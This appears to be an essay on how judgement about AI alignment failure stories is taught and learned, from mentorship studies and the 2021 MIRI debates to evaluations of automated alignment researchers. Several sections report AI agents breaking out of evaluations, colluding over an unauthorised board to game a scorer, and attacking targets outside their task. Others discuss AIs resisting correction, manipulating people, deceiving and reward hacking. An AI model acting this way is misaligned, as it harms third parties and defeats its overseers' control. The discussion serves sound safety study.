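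That difference could have other explanations. A student who can pick the future prizewinner out of several equally productive professors may already have good taste, especially if Yudkowsky is right that only the skilled can recognise skill. The mentor's prize could also have helped former students after they left, since prizewinners influence later prizes and members of the National Academy elect new members. This influence explains a student's honours better than it explains their new research topics.

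In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger studied German mathematics departments after the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome professors. Students had no say in these dismissals, which took some of the world's best mathematicians from Göttingen and left other departments intact. Waldinger estimated that raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation made its doctoral students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 percentage points more likely to become full professors.

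Waldinger's study is much stronger evidence than MATS's alumni figures that good researchers improve their students. But it doesn't separate judgement from the other benefits of a strong department, such as better lectures and technical help. Mathematicians can also check a proof, so a maths student who picks up a bad idea from a professor is more likely to find out than a MATS fellow.

### Inheriting a mentor's blind spots

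Polanyi accepted that an apprentice has to imitate the master to some extent uncritically. Ma and colleagues found that such imitation can go on too long. The most successful students studied original topics and wrote at most a small fraction of their papers with their mentors.

A leading scientist can also limit what a whole field works on. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died prematurely. Their collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published markedly more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to enter the field while the eminent scientist and their circle dominated it.

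Alignment is a small field, and a few mentors train many of its newcomers. The number of fellows Nanda has worked with is about a tenth of the number of MATS alumni. If several people trained by the same mentor agree that a failure story is serious, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached that view independently.

Roman Leventov raised a related concern in April 2023, in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*. (SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, had helped start MATS.) Leventov wanted scholars to get a thorough grounding in the philosophy of science, and he recommended philosophers of mind such as Thomas Metzinger. Scholars with that background would be better able to question a mentor's framework. But Leventov disagreed with people who urged newcomers to be as original as possible.

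MATS replied that its curriculum did not aim for maximum originality either. It thought good original research needs broad knowledge, technical depth and careful examination of assumptions. When it asked how Metzinger would benefit its scholars in particular, Leventov pointed to Metzinger's reflections on how cognitive science had moved between paradigms.

The following month Kidd responded to several criticisms of programmes like MATS in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023). One was that scholars might defer to their mentors and leave important assumptions unexamined. MATS hoped to prevent this by exposing scholars to a variety of views and making them think through their own research plans. It has asked them to include a threat model in these plans, an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, which is close to a failure story. This requirement is useful, but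 a scholar can meet it by restating the mentor's threat model. That would be harder if MATS also asked for the strongest argument against the mentor's model.

### Refine

Refine, a three-month paid fellowship that Adam Shimi ran in London in 2022, was meant to produce researchers who didn't follow anyone. The AI safety company Conjecture hosted it. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi described what discourages newcomers with unusual ideas. Some wrongly believe that they must first master mathematics and philosophy or have a background in machine learning. Those who start on their own struggle to get feedback, because it mostly comes from other researchers and they don't know any. Without it, they find it hard to stay motivated and to make sure their work is relevant to the core problem.

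Five people took part in Refine. Conjecture had hoped it would produce conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas", but it did not. A few weeks after the cohort finished, Shimi announced in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that he planned no more cohorts in the foreseeable future. He said that fully aiming at the original target would take more effort, that MATS was doing a great job of expanding conceptual research and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas, and that he had other work at Conjecture. None of these reasons implies that independence can't be taught.

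Refine's aim had a difficulty that more effort might not have removed. Newcomers need feedback to tell whether a strange idea bears on the problem, but whoever gives that feedback has their own view of what the problem is, so each helpful correction may make the idea a little less strange. A programme could reduce this risk by getting feedback from several people who disagree, though a newcomer might then struggle to satisfy any of them.

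Shimi may also have judged the results too early. In 2023 one of the five, Tamsin Leake, founded Orthogonal, a small research group with an unusual plan for specifying an AI's goal mathematically. The plan may not work, and Leake might have pursued it without Refine, but Leake is the kind of researcher Shimi wanted to produce. In the discussion on Conjecture's post, a reader asked whether anyone had statistics on similar programmes, and Shimi knew of none.

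### Deferring for now

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025) advises newcomers on deference. tsvibt, who wrote it, had about ten years' experience of the hardest alignment problems and had mentored a number of people "with unknown success", but warned that the advice came without evidence.

According to tsvibt, newcomers should assume that they already defer to others on many important questions. Deferring is normal and necessary, but it will probably keep them from contributing much until they notice where they defer and start investigating those questions themselves. Background questions need the most care, because the answers determine what a researcher looks into. For example, a fellow who adopts a mentor's assumption that AI capabilities won't advance in one large jump may spend years without examining any failure story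 that involves such a jump.

Newcomers can also question too much. In tsvibt's view, those who ask "what even is alignment?" are often picking the assumption that is easiest to question, and so avoid learning what a more experienced person is trying to tell them.

tsvibt recommends playing the builder-breaker game five or ten times as much as people otherwise would. Beginners should mostly work on complete proposals, because someone who studies one component at a time may not notice that a proposal has only moved the hard part to another component. When a proposal fails, they should turn the failure into a sweeping rule, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to refute it. This would give them some practice at judging how many proposals a failure story applies to.

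tsvibt tells mentors to experiment with firm but very abstract advice. A climbing coach, for instance, would suggest trying a wider range of methods instead of saying where to put a foot. Mentors should also generally avoid telling people whom to trust on a key question, since the real lesson would be to defer.

Nanda's approach conflicts with this, because abstract advice doesn't label anything as right or wrong. Learners also need to be told some things directly. The laser builders needed to know that one lead had to be short, and advice to try more arrangements could have delayed them by months.

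A mentor could combine the two approaches by waiting, as in ShadowBox, to share their own ranking until the fellow has ranked a few failure stories and given reasons. Unlike a panel that wrote its reasons in advance, the mentor can then discuss the differences with the fellow. Together they can work out whether the fellow missed something or the mentor is relying on an assumption the fellow doesn't share. If the fellow always switches to the mentor's ranking and can't say what was wrong with their own, they are probably just deferring.

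The reading list in tsvibt's post fits poorly with the rest of the advice. It recommends little beyond Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment, including his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. tsvibt argues that nobody has written down the right questions yet, so newcomers can't learn them by reading. But someone who starts with a single author will absorb many of that author's background assumptions before learning to doubt them. Two mentors who disagree might be a better start, because the newcomer can't defer to both.

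## The 2021 MIRI conversations, in which experts tried to explain their intuitions

In the autumn of 2021, MIRI opened chat channels in which Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment with Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and others. It published the logs almost unedited, so newcomers can read how experienced people disagree. Yudkowsky thought humanity was on course to fail by a wide margin, while the others were more hopeful, or at least less certain. They all knew the field and were trying to understand one another, so the conversations were a good test of whether talk alone can pass on a sense of which failure stories matter.

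### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo and Yudkowsky began on 5 September with one of Ngo's reasons for optimism. He expected AI systems to be doing most of the alignment research before they became dangerous. He thought an AI might understand the world much better than people do and still have no long-term goals, because nobody had trained it to pursue any.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because very little of what it has learned depends on the paint. He thought that doing important research and taking over the world similarly have a lot in common, since both require searching for actions that lead to a particular result. He called the shared part "deep problem-solving patterns". An AI trained to succeed at many hard problems would probably learn these patterns before it learned a separate trick for each problem. In his failure story, developers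 try to build a researcher but get a general planner that could use the same ability against them.

Ngo pointed out that GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, could do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals. He added that a network trained on mathematics, unlike humans, had not evolved by struggling to survive. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns, which he didn't expect to add up to real research. He conceded that a superhuman theorem prover might be fairly safe. If a machine-checked proof could save the world, he said, he would drop everything else and work on that, but he knew of no such theorem.

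Yudkowsky then tried an argument that didn't require Ngo to share his picture of intelligence. He said that people who don't know what two skills have in common will overestimate how easily an AI could have one without the other, so Ngo should lower his estimate even before learning the details. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to make the opposite mistake and lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any mind able to see could also hear. They therefore still needed the details, which Yudkowsky said he had never had much luck explaining to anybody.

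### Homework that nobody had written

On 8 September Yudkowsky compared the people he argued with to inventors of perpetual motion machines. When he refuted one design, they came back with a more complicated one, whose flaw was harder to follow. He also recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's story about students in Brazil who could recite that light is polarised when it reflects from "a medium with an index", but didn't realise that this applied to sunlight on water. Yudkowsky thought his readers likewise knew his terms but couldn't see what they applied to. He thought they needed homework exercises but didn't know which ones to set, because he had a talent for the subject and had needed fewer himself.

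He could say what had worked for him. He knew of two processes that find ways to reach a result, human intelligence and evolution, but he couldn't see the general idea from two examples. Then he wrote a story about a time loop that had to be consistent with itself. Only events that ended with the traveller going back in time could happen, and the people who built the machine would have stopped him, so they had to die. The result looked like the work of a ruthless planner, although no mind had planned it. This third example made him understand the general idea. Later he told people to imagine a dangerous AI as a faulty time machine whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips. That didn't work, which he thought was because they hadn't done the same homework.

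Ngo kept offering specific proposals, which turned out to be more productive. He asked why an AI that only writes down plans for people to read should be dangerous. Yudkowsky asked him to guess the answer, and Ngo predicted a version of the faked camera feed, in which the AI learns to write plans that get good feedback rather than plans that are good. Yudkowsky's answer was instead that a plan is a series of steps leading to a result, and a powerful enough plan is dangerous whoever carries it out, even if the developers get exactly what they asked for.

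Ngo suggested a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that this made sense and might be slightly safer. He then set an exercise, which was to give the planner the real world as its next hypothetical problem, without changing anything inside it, and think about how close the safe-looking system was to the dangerous one.

In this exercise, which any teacher could use, the learner takes whatever is supposed to make a proposal safe and looks for the smallest change in use that would remove the protection. Yudkowsky said he didn't know what exercises to set, but he came up with this one the same day because Ngo had given him what he regarded as a specific mistake to work on.

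In their conversation of 14 September, Yudkowsky described another exercise, on expected utility, the theory that a rational agent weighs each outcome by its probability and value. The learner studies an agent whose choices seem to break the theory's rules and works out how to take money from it, a few dozen times over. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a dollar for each swap they prefer. A trader can lead them from tea to juice to coffee and back to tea, leaving them with the same drink and three dollars less.

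An exercise like this has a right answer, so a learner can find out whether they have understood. But Yudkowsky said he would skip the work himself and immediately adopt the view he expected to hold after it. A learner who did the same would be deferring to the teacher about what the exercises would show. Later in the session, Yudkowsky said that trying to convey the real source of his knowledge "feels doomed".

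### What had the theory predicted?

Ngo wanted evidence that he could assess without sharing Yudkowsky's intuition. In a later exchange, which introduces the log of Shah and Yudkowsky, he compared his position to hearing the financier George Soros say that some event follows from his theory of reflexivity. An outsider can't tell whether the theory implies the event or Soros has made it fit. A full explanation of Yudkowsky's theory would be best, but that had proved very difficult, so Ngo asked for impressive predictions made in advance.

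Yudkowsky thought Ngo was using the wrong test. Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune, but nobody rejects probability theory for not having led to a similar discovery. He thought Ngo should be asking how we know that real AI systems will resemble the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to predict anything. He contrasted the well-defined way calculus applies to the planets with the confused way people often apply the theory of evolution to culture.

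Yudkowsky is right that a piece of mathematics doesn't need a track record. But his failure story also depends on the empirical claim that training will produce deep patterns before people can get enough help from shallow ones, and it was fair of Ngo to ask for a track record for that claim.

John Wentworth came closest to meeting it in the comments, though his example was about bacteria. Many bacteria have pathways for turning one chemical into another and back again, which uses energy. Wentworth predicted that a cell will shut down whichever of the two pathways it doesn't currently need. If biologists found a cell running both, they should also find that it gains something useful from doing so. If they looked for a benefit and found none, that would be strong evidence against the theory. This was a real prediction, because Wentworth hadn't checked whether any of it was true.

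In another session Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for predictions about AI. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any and said he couldn't usually derive such predictions from his model. They then tried to design a test that compared GPT-3 with people of below-average intelligence. Ngo suggested having the people study an economics textbook for a month and then answer questions. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks, and that the people should read a thousand online arguments about inflation instead. He also wouldn't accept an AI publishing scientific papers as evidence, because he thought journals were already full of empty ones. He believed that real science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages, which resembles Collins's collective tacit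 knowledge. Ngo found the view reasonable but noted that it made it harder to find predictions on which they disagreed.

Even the predictions they did make were hard to use. Both expected AI to master mathematics before science, so success in mathematics doesn't show which of them was right. Yudkowsky doubted that a GPT-5 with GPT-3's architecture, more layers and more training would write correct scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, was also trained to reason through reinforcement learning, so it can't be used to test his prediction.

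Secrecy was a further obstacle. Ngo argued in a document that AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with far less generality than people had expected, and that this would continue. Yudkowsky wrote in the margin that he had a more detailed picture of what current systems lacked but wouldn't publish it, since a correct list could help somebody build a dangerous AI. His motive may have been good, but Ngo couldn't examine the reasons for his conclusion.

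### Where people changed their minds

Ngo changed his view a little when he and Yudkowsky discussed what it would take to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky listed steps such as coming up with new concepts, working out which questions to ask and planning how to answer them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does only a small part of this. Ngo found the argument "fairly persuasive". He became more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would arrive with a sudden jump in ability, but he also expected it to take longer. He wasn't sure how far to trust the change, because he might only have been responding to a vague feeling that intelligence is magic.

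Yudkowsky had argued that a ban on advanced AI would require threats of military force against America's own allies. Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in several of the discussions, pointed out that the most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends on one Dutch company, ASML, for its key machines. Yudkowsky said this had changed his view somewhat. The two then agreed that if ASML disappeared, the world would probably take between two and ten years to replace it.

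One reader moved towards Yudkowsky's view after an exchange with Wentworth in the comments. The reader hadn't seen why developers shouldn't reward an AI for well-meant answers while people can still understand the answers, and expect the good intentions to carry over to harder questions, as competence does. Wentworth replied that almost any demanding task rewards competence, but a reward for good intentions is much harder to get right. The reader then thought of people who behave worse as they gain power, looked for a counterexample, and couldn't find a natural one.

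In all three cases, someone had a particular question and got a fact or a step of reasoning relevant to it. Yudkowsky's analogies about cars and time machines seem to have had less effect. The cases are few and the changes were modest, but they suggest that a teacher should first find out exactly where the learner gets stuck.

### Two people asking for a concrete story

Shah wrote a summary of the debate for a newsletter and asked the participants to check it. Yudkowsky asked him not to call anything his "main argument", because he had chosen his replies to suit Ngo's questions and would have said different things to someone else. Anyone who reads the logs to learn Yudkowsky's judgement is therefore learning from answers he tailored to one person.

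When Shah and Yudkowsky talked in November, Yudkowsky suggested that other people were more optimistic than he was because they kept their plans too abstract. Someone who says that AI will "help with alignment research" can imagine a machine that delivers a complete theory when they are asked how useful it will be. When they are asked how safe it is, they can imagine a machine that finds relevant papers instead.

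Shah answered with three examples. An AI could give readable names to the parts of a neural network, rewrite the network as ordinary computer code, or search for situations in which another AI would behave badly. Yudkowsky thought these were sensible things to try, but he expected that better tools would at most show people that their system was planning to kill them, without telling them how to make it stop.

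Shah likewise complained that people telling stories of disaster described in detail how a superintelligence might wipe everyone out, but were vague about how anyone had built it and why it was misaligned. Yudkowsky supplied the missing part by imagining a larger relative of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to plan in games. Its developers train it on video games, text, puzzles and tasks for robots. It learns to plan from the games and learns about people from the text they wrote. Some of its tasks involve people, and it manipulates them to get a higher score, much as a Super Mario player plans around the monsters.

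Shah accepted most of this. He asked what would happen if developers trained an AI on weak, safe tasks that people can judge, such as replying to messages. Yudkowsky expected the AI to keep its planning ability on more powerful tasks but lose its willingness to accept correction. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure. He used the car example against Yudkowsky, arguing that training on safe tasks needn't make an AI behave badly on dangerous ones, just as training on blue cars doesn't make it bad at driving red ones.

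Yudkowsky referred him to an example from Nate Soares about getting a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. A thorough plan would include stopping people from filling the room with fog. Similarly, a thorough plan for almost any goal includes stopping people from interfering, so an AI that is good at planning has a reason to resist correction. This explanation at least gives a mechanism, unlike "it might not generalise". It is an open question whether ordinary training would produce an AI that plans this thoroughly for a goal of its own.

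### Edge case or default

Shah called a problem Yudkowsky raised something that could go wrong, "as opposed to something that almost certainly goes wrong". Yudkowsky described his disagreement with Christiano in similar terms in a comment under Christiano's 2021 essay on methodology. He said that they both accept much the same failure stories, but that Christiano treats them as strange edge cases while Yudkowsky regards them as the default.

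The difference hardly affects how Christiano plays the builder-breaker game, since he drops a proposal if there is any plausible story in which it fails, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding how worried to be or whether to rely on a method that sometimes fails. A student could learn to tell all these stories and still not know which of the two men to believe about how likely they are.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about how suddenly AI would transform the world, starting from Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Christiano expected very large effects from AI before anyone built a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change. They had trouble finding anything to bet on but settled on one event, which Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that by 2025 an AI would reach the gold medal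 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on questions of this kind. But the systems didn't solve the hardest problem, which Christiano had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving. The bet was about the speed of progress in mathematics, so its result is weak evidence about whether advanced AI will resist correction.

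### What they said afterwards

In a note added before publication, Yudkowsky attributed some of the trouble to his having arrived with things he wanted to say while Ngo had arrived with questions. As a result, Yudkowsky often seemed to be evading the questions. He thought the conversation might have gone better if both had begun by stating their positions.

Ngo wrote in the comments that he now had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's idea and could probably invent an analogy about as good as the laser one. He still didn't know why Yudkowsky found the idea so much more compelling than he did. Yudkowsky might understand its implications better, or the two might differ in how far they trusted very general ideas.

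So Ngo could explain the idea without being convinced by it. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* goes further by restating, in its writer's own terms, a model learned mainly from Yudkowsky. The writer expects to do well at an ideological Turing test on this subject, which means answering questions so much like Yudkowsky that people couldn't tell the difference. Nobody seems to have run the test, though it would be easy to do.

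### When an intuition deserves trust

Yudkowsky may have had real expertise that he couldn't put into words, or just a strong feeling that no amount of explanation could turn into knowledge. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman worked out how to tell these apart. Klein, who later developed the ShadowBox exercises, admired the intuition of firefighters and nurses, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how confident people go wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions.

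First, the environment must be regular, so that the signs an expert notices reliably predict what happens next. Second, the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions, and some can detect an infection before the blood test does. People who pick shares or forecast distant political events generally don't meet them, however long they have been doing it. Experts' confidence doesn't help to tell the two groups apart, because a worthless intuition can feel as certain as a sound one.

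Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Similarly, if a senior alignment researcher declares an approach hopeless and everyone then abandons it, the lack of results will seem to prove the researcher right.

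Yudkowsky meets the conditions for part of what he knows. Problems about money pumps and expected utility have right answers, and he had worked through many of them. He had no comparable practice in predicting what trained networks become when they are far more capable than people. On a related question, he admitted that he had concentrated on self-improving AI systems and overlooked the possibility that developers would get great gains just by using more computing power.

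Ngo, Shah and Christiano could learn from machine learning experiments, which often give results within days. These experiments are good training for judging current systems, but they don't cover systems that understand more than their overseers. Ngo admitted that he had fitted his account of GPT-3 to events after they happened, and that he had previously been closer to Yudkowsky's view. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise", meaning that a person can have excellent intuitions about one task and poor ones about a similar-looking task without noticing the boundary between them.

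By this standard, none of the experts had earned trust in their intuition about the odds, which they disagreed about most. They could still be right, and their arguments can be good even if their intuition is unreliable. A teacher could reasonably teach the skills that experts have practised with some feedback, such as finding the flaw in a planner that only solves hypothetical problems, and present the probabilities as one expert's opinion.

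### Eight weeks of argument

Nobody measured opinions during the MIRI conversations, so it's hard to say how much anyone's view changed. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more controlled version, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were worried about AI, and all of them were specialists in the subject. The other eleven were sceptical, and most were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events over months or a few years.

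For eight weeks the worried participants and the sceptics read and discussed each other's arguments, and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. By the end, neither group had moved substantially towards the other. The median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

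In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the worried group and the sceptics expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. The researchers concluded that misunderstanding explained little of the disagreement. The groups differed more about the distant future, and about how much evidence somebody should need before believing in an unprecedented disaster. Their forecasts were much closer for a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

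The sample was only twenty-two people, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so undecided newcomers might have changed their views more. The study also measured beliefs about one final probability, not skill at judging particular failure stories. Even so, it is the best evidence that long, serious argument between informed people can leave their intuitions about AI risk almost unchanged. The superforecasters had received plenty of feedback, but on much shorter-term questions, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions give no reason to favour their intuitions here either.

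### The attack on Hugging Face

Some of the missing feedback arrived in 2026. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and began as part of ARC, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

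Anadolu Agency reported another such case in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), and said the breaches happened during evaluations that were set up wrongly. The UK's AI Security Institute later ran repeated trials in a simulation, which The Next Web describes in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without its usual filters attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated trials are more useful for teaching than a single incident, because learners can predict a rate and see how far off they were.

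These events are relevant to stories in which an AI breaks rules, or cooperates with other AIs in ways nobody intended, because this helps with its task. Anyone who dismissed all such stories as science fiction was wrong. The events also support part of the escape story about the coding assistant, in the version that explains the escape by how the assistant was trained. The Hugging Face agents left their test environment while pursuing something connected with their score, and METR's explanation doesn't assume that they resented their restrictions.

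The quieter stories remain untested. If an AI gathered influence in ways that no human viewer could spot, as in Christiano's camera example, there would be no report like METR's. The incidents also don't show that an AI has kept a harmful goal of its own for a long time, or behaved well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. A learner who studied only the failures that somebody noticed might conclude that AI systems are bad at hiding things.

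Both sides of the 2021 debate can also cite the incidents as support. In Yudkowsky's story about the relative of MuZero, the developers recognise an early warning sign as serious but cannot fix the underlying problem. Ngo had written that compelling examples of misalignment would accumulate before a catastrophe and make people take the problem more seriously. After the attack OpenAI did pause some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). The two accounts agree up to this point, but differ over whether developers' fixes will still work on much more capable systems.

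### How much can the early failures teach?

Christiano thinks researchers can learn a great deal from such failures. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, when a mistake could be fatal, but he argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can study small models of alignment failures and aim for standards for understanding neural networks that nobody yet meets. Unlike in ordinary science, he says, developers can go on without solving the problem, and they get no clear feedback about which analogies are right.

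Yudkowsky answers, in his 2022 list and in the conversation with Shah, that the lessons from weaker systems will stop applying when they are most needed. He argues that people can label good and bad behaviour only while an AI is too weak to fool or harm them. A much more capable system will face choices unlike any in its training, and may think in ways that its training never corrected. On this view, developers could fix a long series of problems in weaker systems and become more confident without being any safer.

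The incidents of 2026 support Christiano's claim that informative failures can come early enough to study. They don't refute Yudkowsky, who never said that weak systems would behave well. Researchers could test part of the disagreement by developing a repair on one generation of models and applying it unchanged to the next. Christiano's view would gain support if the repair kept working through several large jumps in ability, and Yudkowsky's would if each generation needed a new one. Learners could write down their predictions before every round, which would give them some of the practice with feedback that the experts in the MIRI conversations never had, though only on systems weak enough to test safely.

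## Teaching the judgement to AI systems

AI systems now do some alignment research, so the question about newcomers also applies to them. They have read far more than any newcomer but have never worked beside a mentor. Harry Collins doubts that they can acquire the judgement. In an article on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, he wrote that human intelligence is collective, a property of societies rather than individuals. On this view, a model lacks collective tacit knowledge because it has never lived in a community.

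### The paper that physicists ignored

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) illustrates the argument with a paper that Collins once sent to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists. The paper, by a physics professor, radically criticised the standard type of detector, and one of the physicists said that its author clearly knew how to write a scientific paper. The group still decided not to look into it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, who had achieved little in science. The journal's contributors mostly cited one another, and the paper looked like the typical attacks on relativity that physicists had stopped taking seriously. This is close to judging a failure story, since the physicists had to decide whether a paper that looked competent deserved their time.

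According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn to make such decisions mainly by talking in small groups of experts, and language models don't take part in those conversations. New know-how also usually spreads by word of mouth before anyone writes it down, as it did among the laser builders. A model might reach similar decisions from the statistics of written physics, but it would then reject every radical new idea. Physicists make exceptions, as they did when they considered Joe Weber's claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

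One reply is that a lot of unstated practice leaves traces in writing. An author's record and a journal's citations are public, and a model could learn which patterns go with papers that experts ignore. Developers also train models on human feedback, which is somewhat like a mentor's correction. Collins and Thorne partly agree. They accept that human trainers can put some of what experts say into a model, and that a model might one day learn from the speech of a scientific community, as Collins did during 45 years among these physicists. But they add that Collins lacked a general apprenticeship in physics, and that a model would need a similarly structured upbringing.

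Their argument is probably weaker for alignment than for physics, because alignment researchers do much of their arguing in public. A model can read the MIRI conversations, ARC's counterexamples and the comments underneath. Like a newcomer who lives far from Berkeley, it can't read the objections that researchers considered and dropped without mentioning them.

Collins and Thorne also argue that when models suddenly improve at some kind of problem, the improvement may come from people writing down the solution or training it in, rather than from better reasoning. That explanation would be harder to defend if models made progress on problems that people hadn't already solved.

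### Ten failures with a score

As part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could invent training methods that make a model behave better (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026). Four agents first surveyed the literature on one alignment failure. Five others, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on fixing that failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't change its reasons afterwards. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and shared it with the others.

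The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's mark and a perfect mark the method closed. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. The table gives the best result for each failure. The target models differed, so the percentages don't show which failures are easiest to fix.

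| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
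| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of pursuing the goal | 96% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

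For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues "do not treat this as a direct comparison", because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. The researchers might have fixed this if they could have seen their results and tried again.

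Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. They suggest that such agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That may be true of finding a method once somebody has chosen the problem and the measure of success.

The study doesn't test whether agents can judge failure stories, because it measured success by benchmark score rather than by anyone's judgement. Chen and colleagues chose this design to prevent fallible human reviewers from letting an agent's errors through. But people had already decided that these ten failures mattered and had inspected the benchmarks by hand. No agent had to decide whether power seeking deserved more work than social bias, or whether a failure outside the ten was worse than either. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to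 optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Another version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reflects this limit.

Even with a score, somebody still has to judge whether a model that deceives people less is worth having if it also follows instructions less well. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They passed the check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

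The agents' choice of methods partly supports Collins and Thorne. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals followed one published approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues added an AI judge that rejected unoriginal proposals, the agents became more inventive and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate test of behaviour, the more original method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so originality didn't reliably lead to a better method.

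### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions with no score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model that works with tables is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

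The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both reviewers praised the literature surveys and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But they rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

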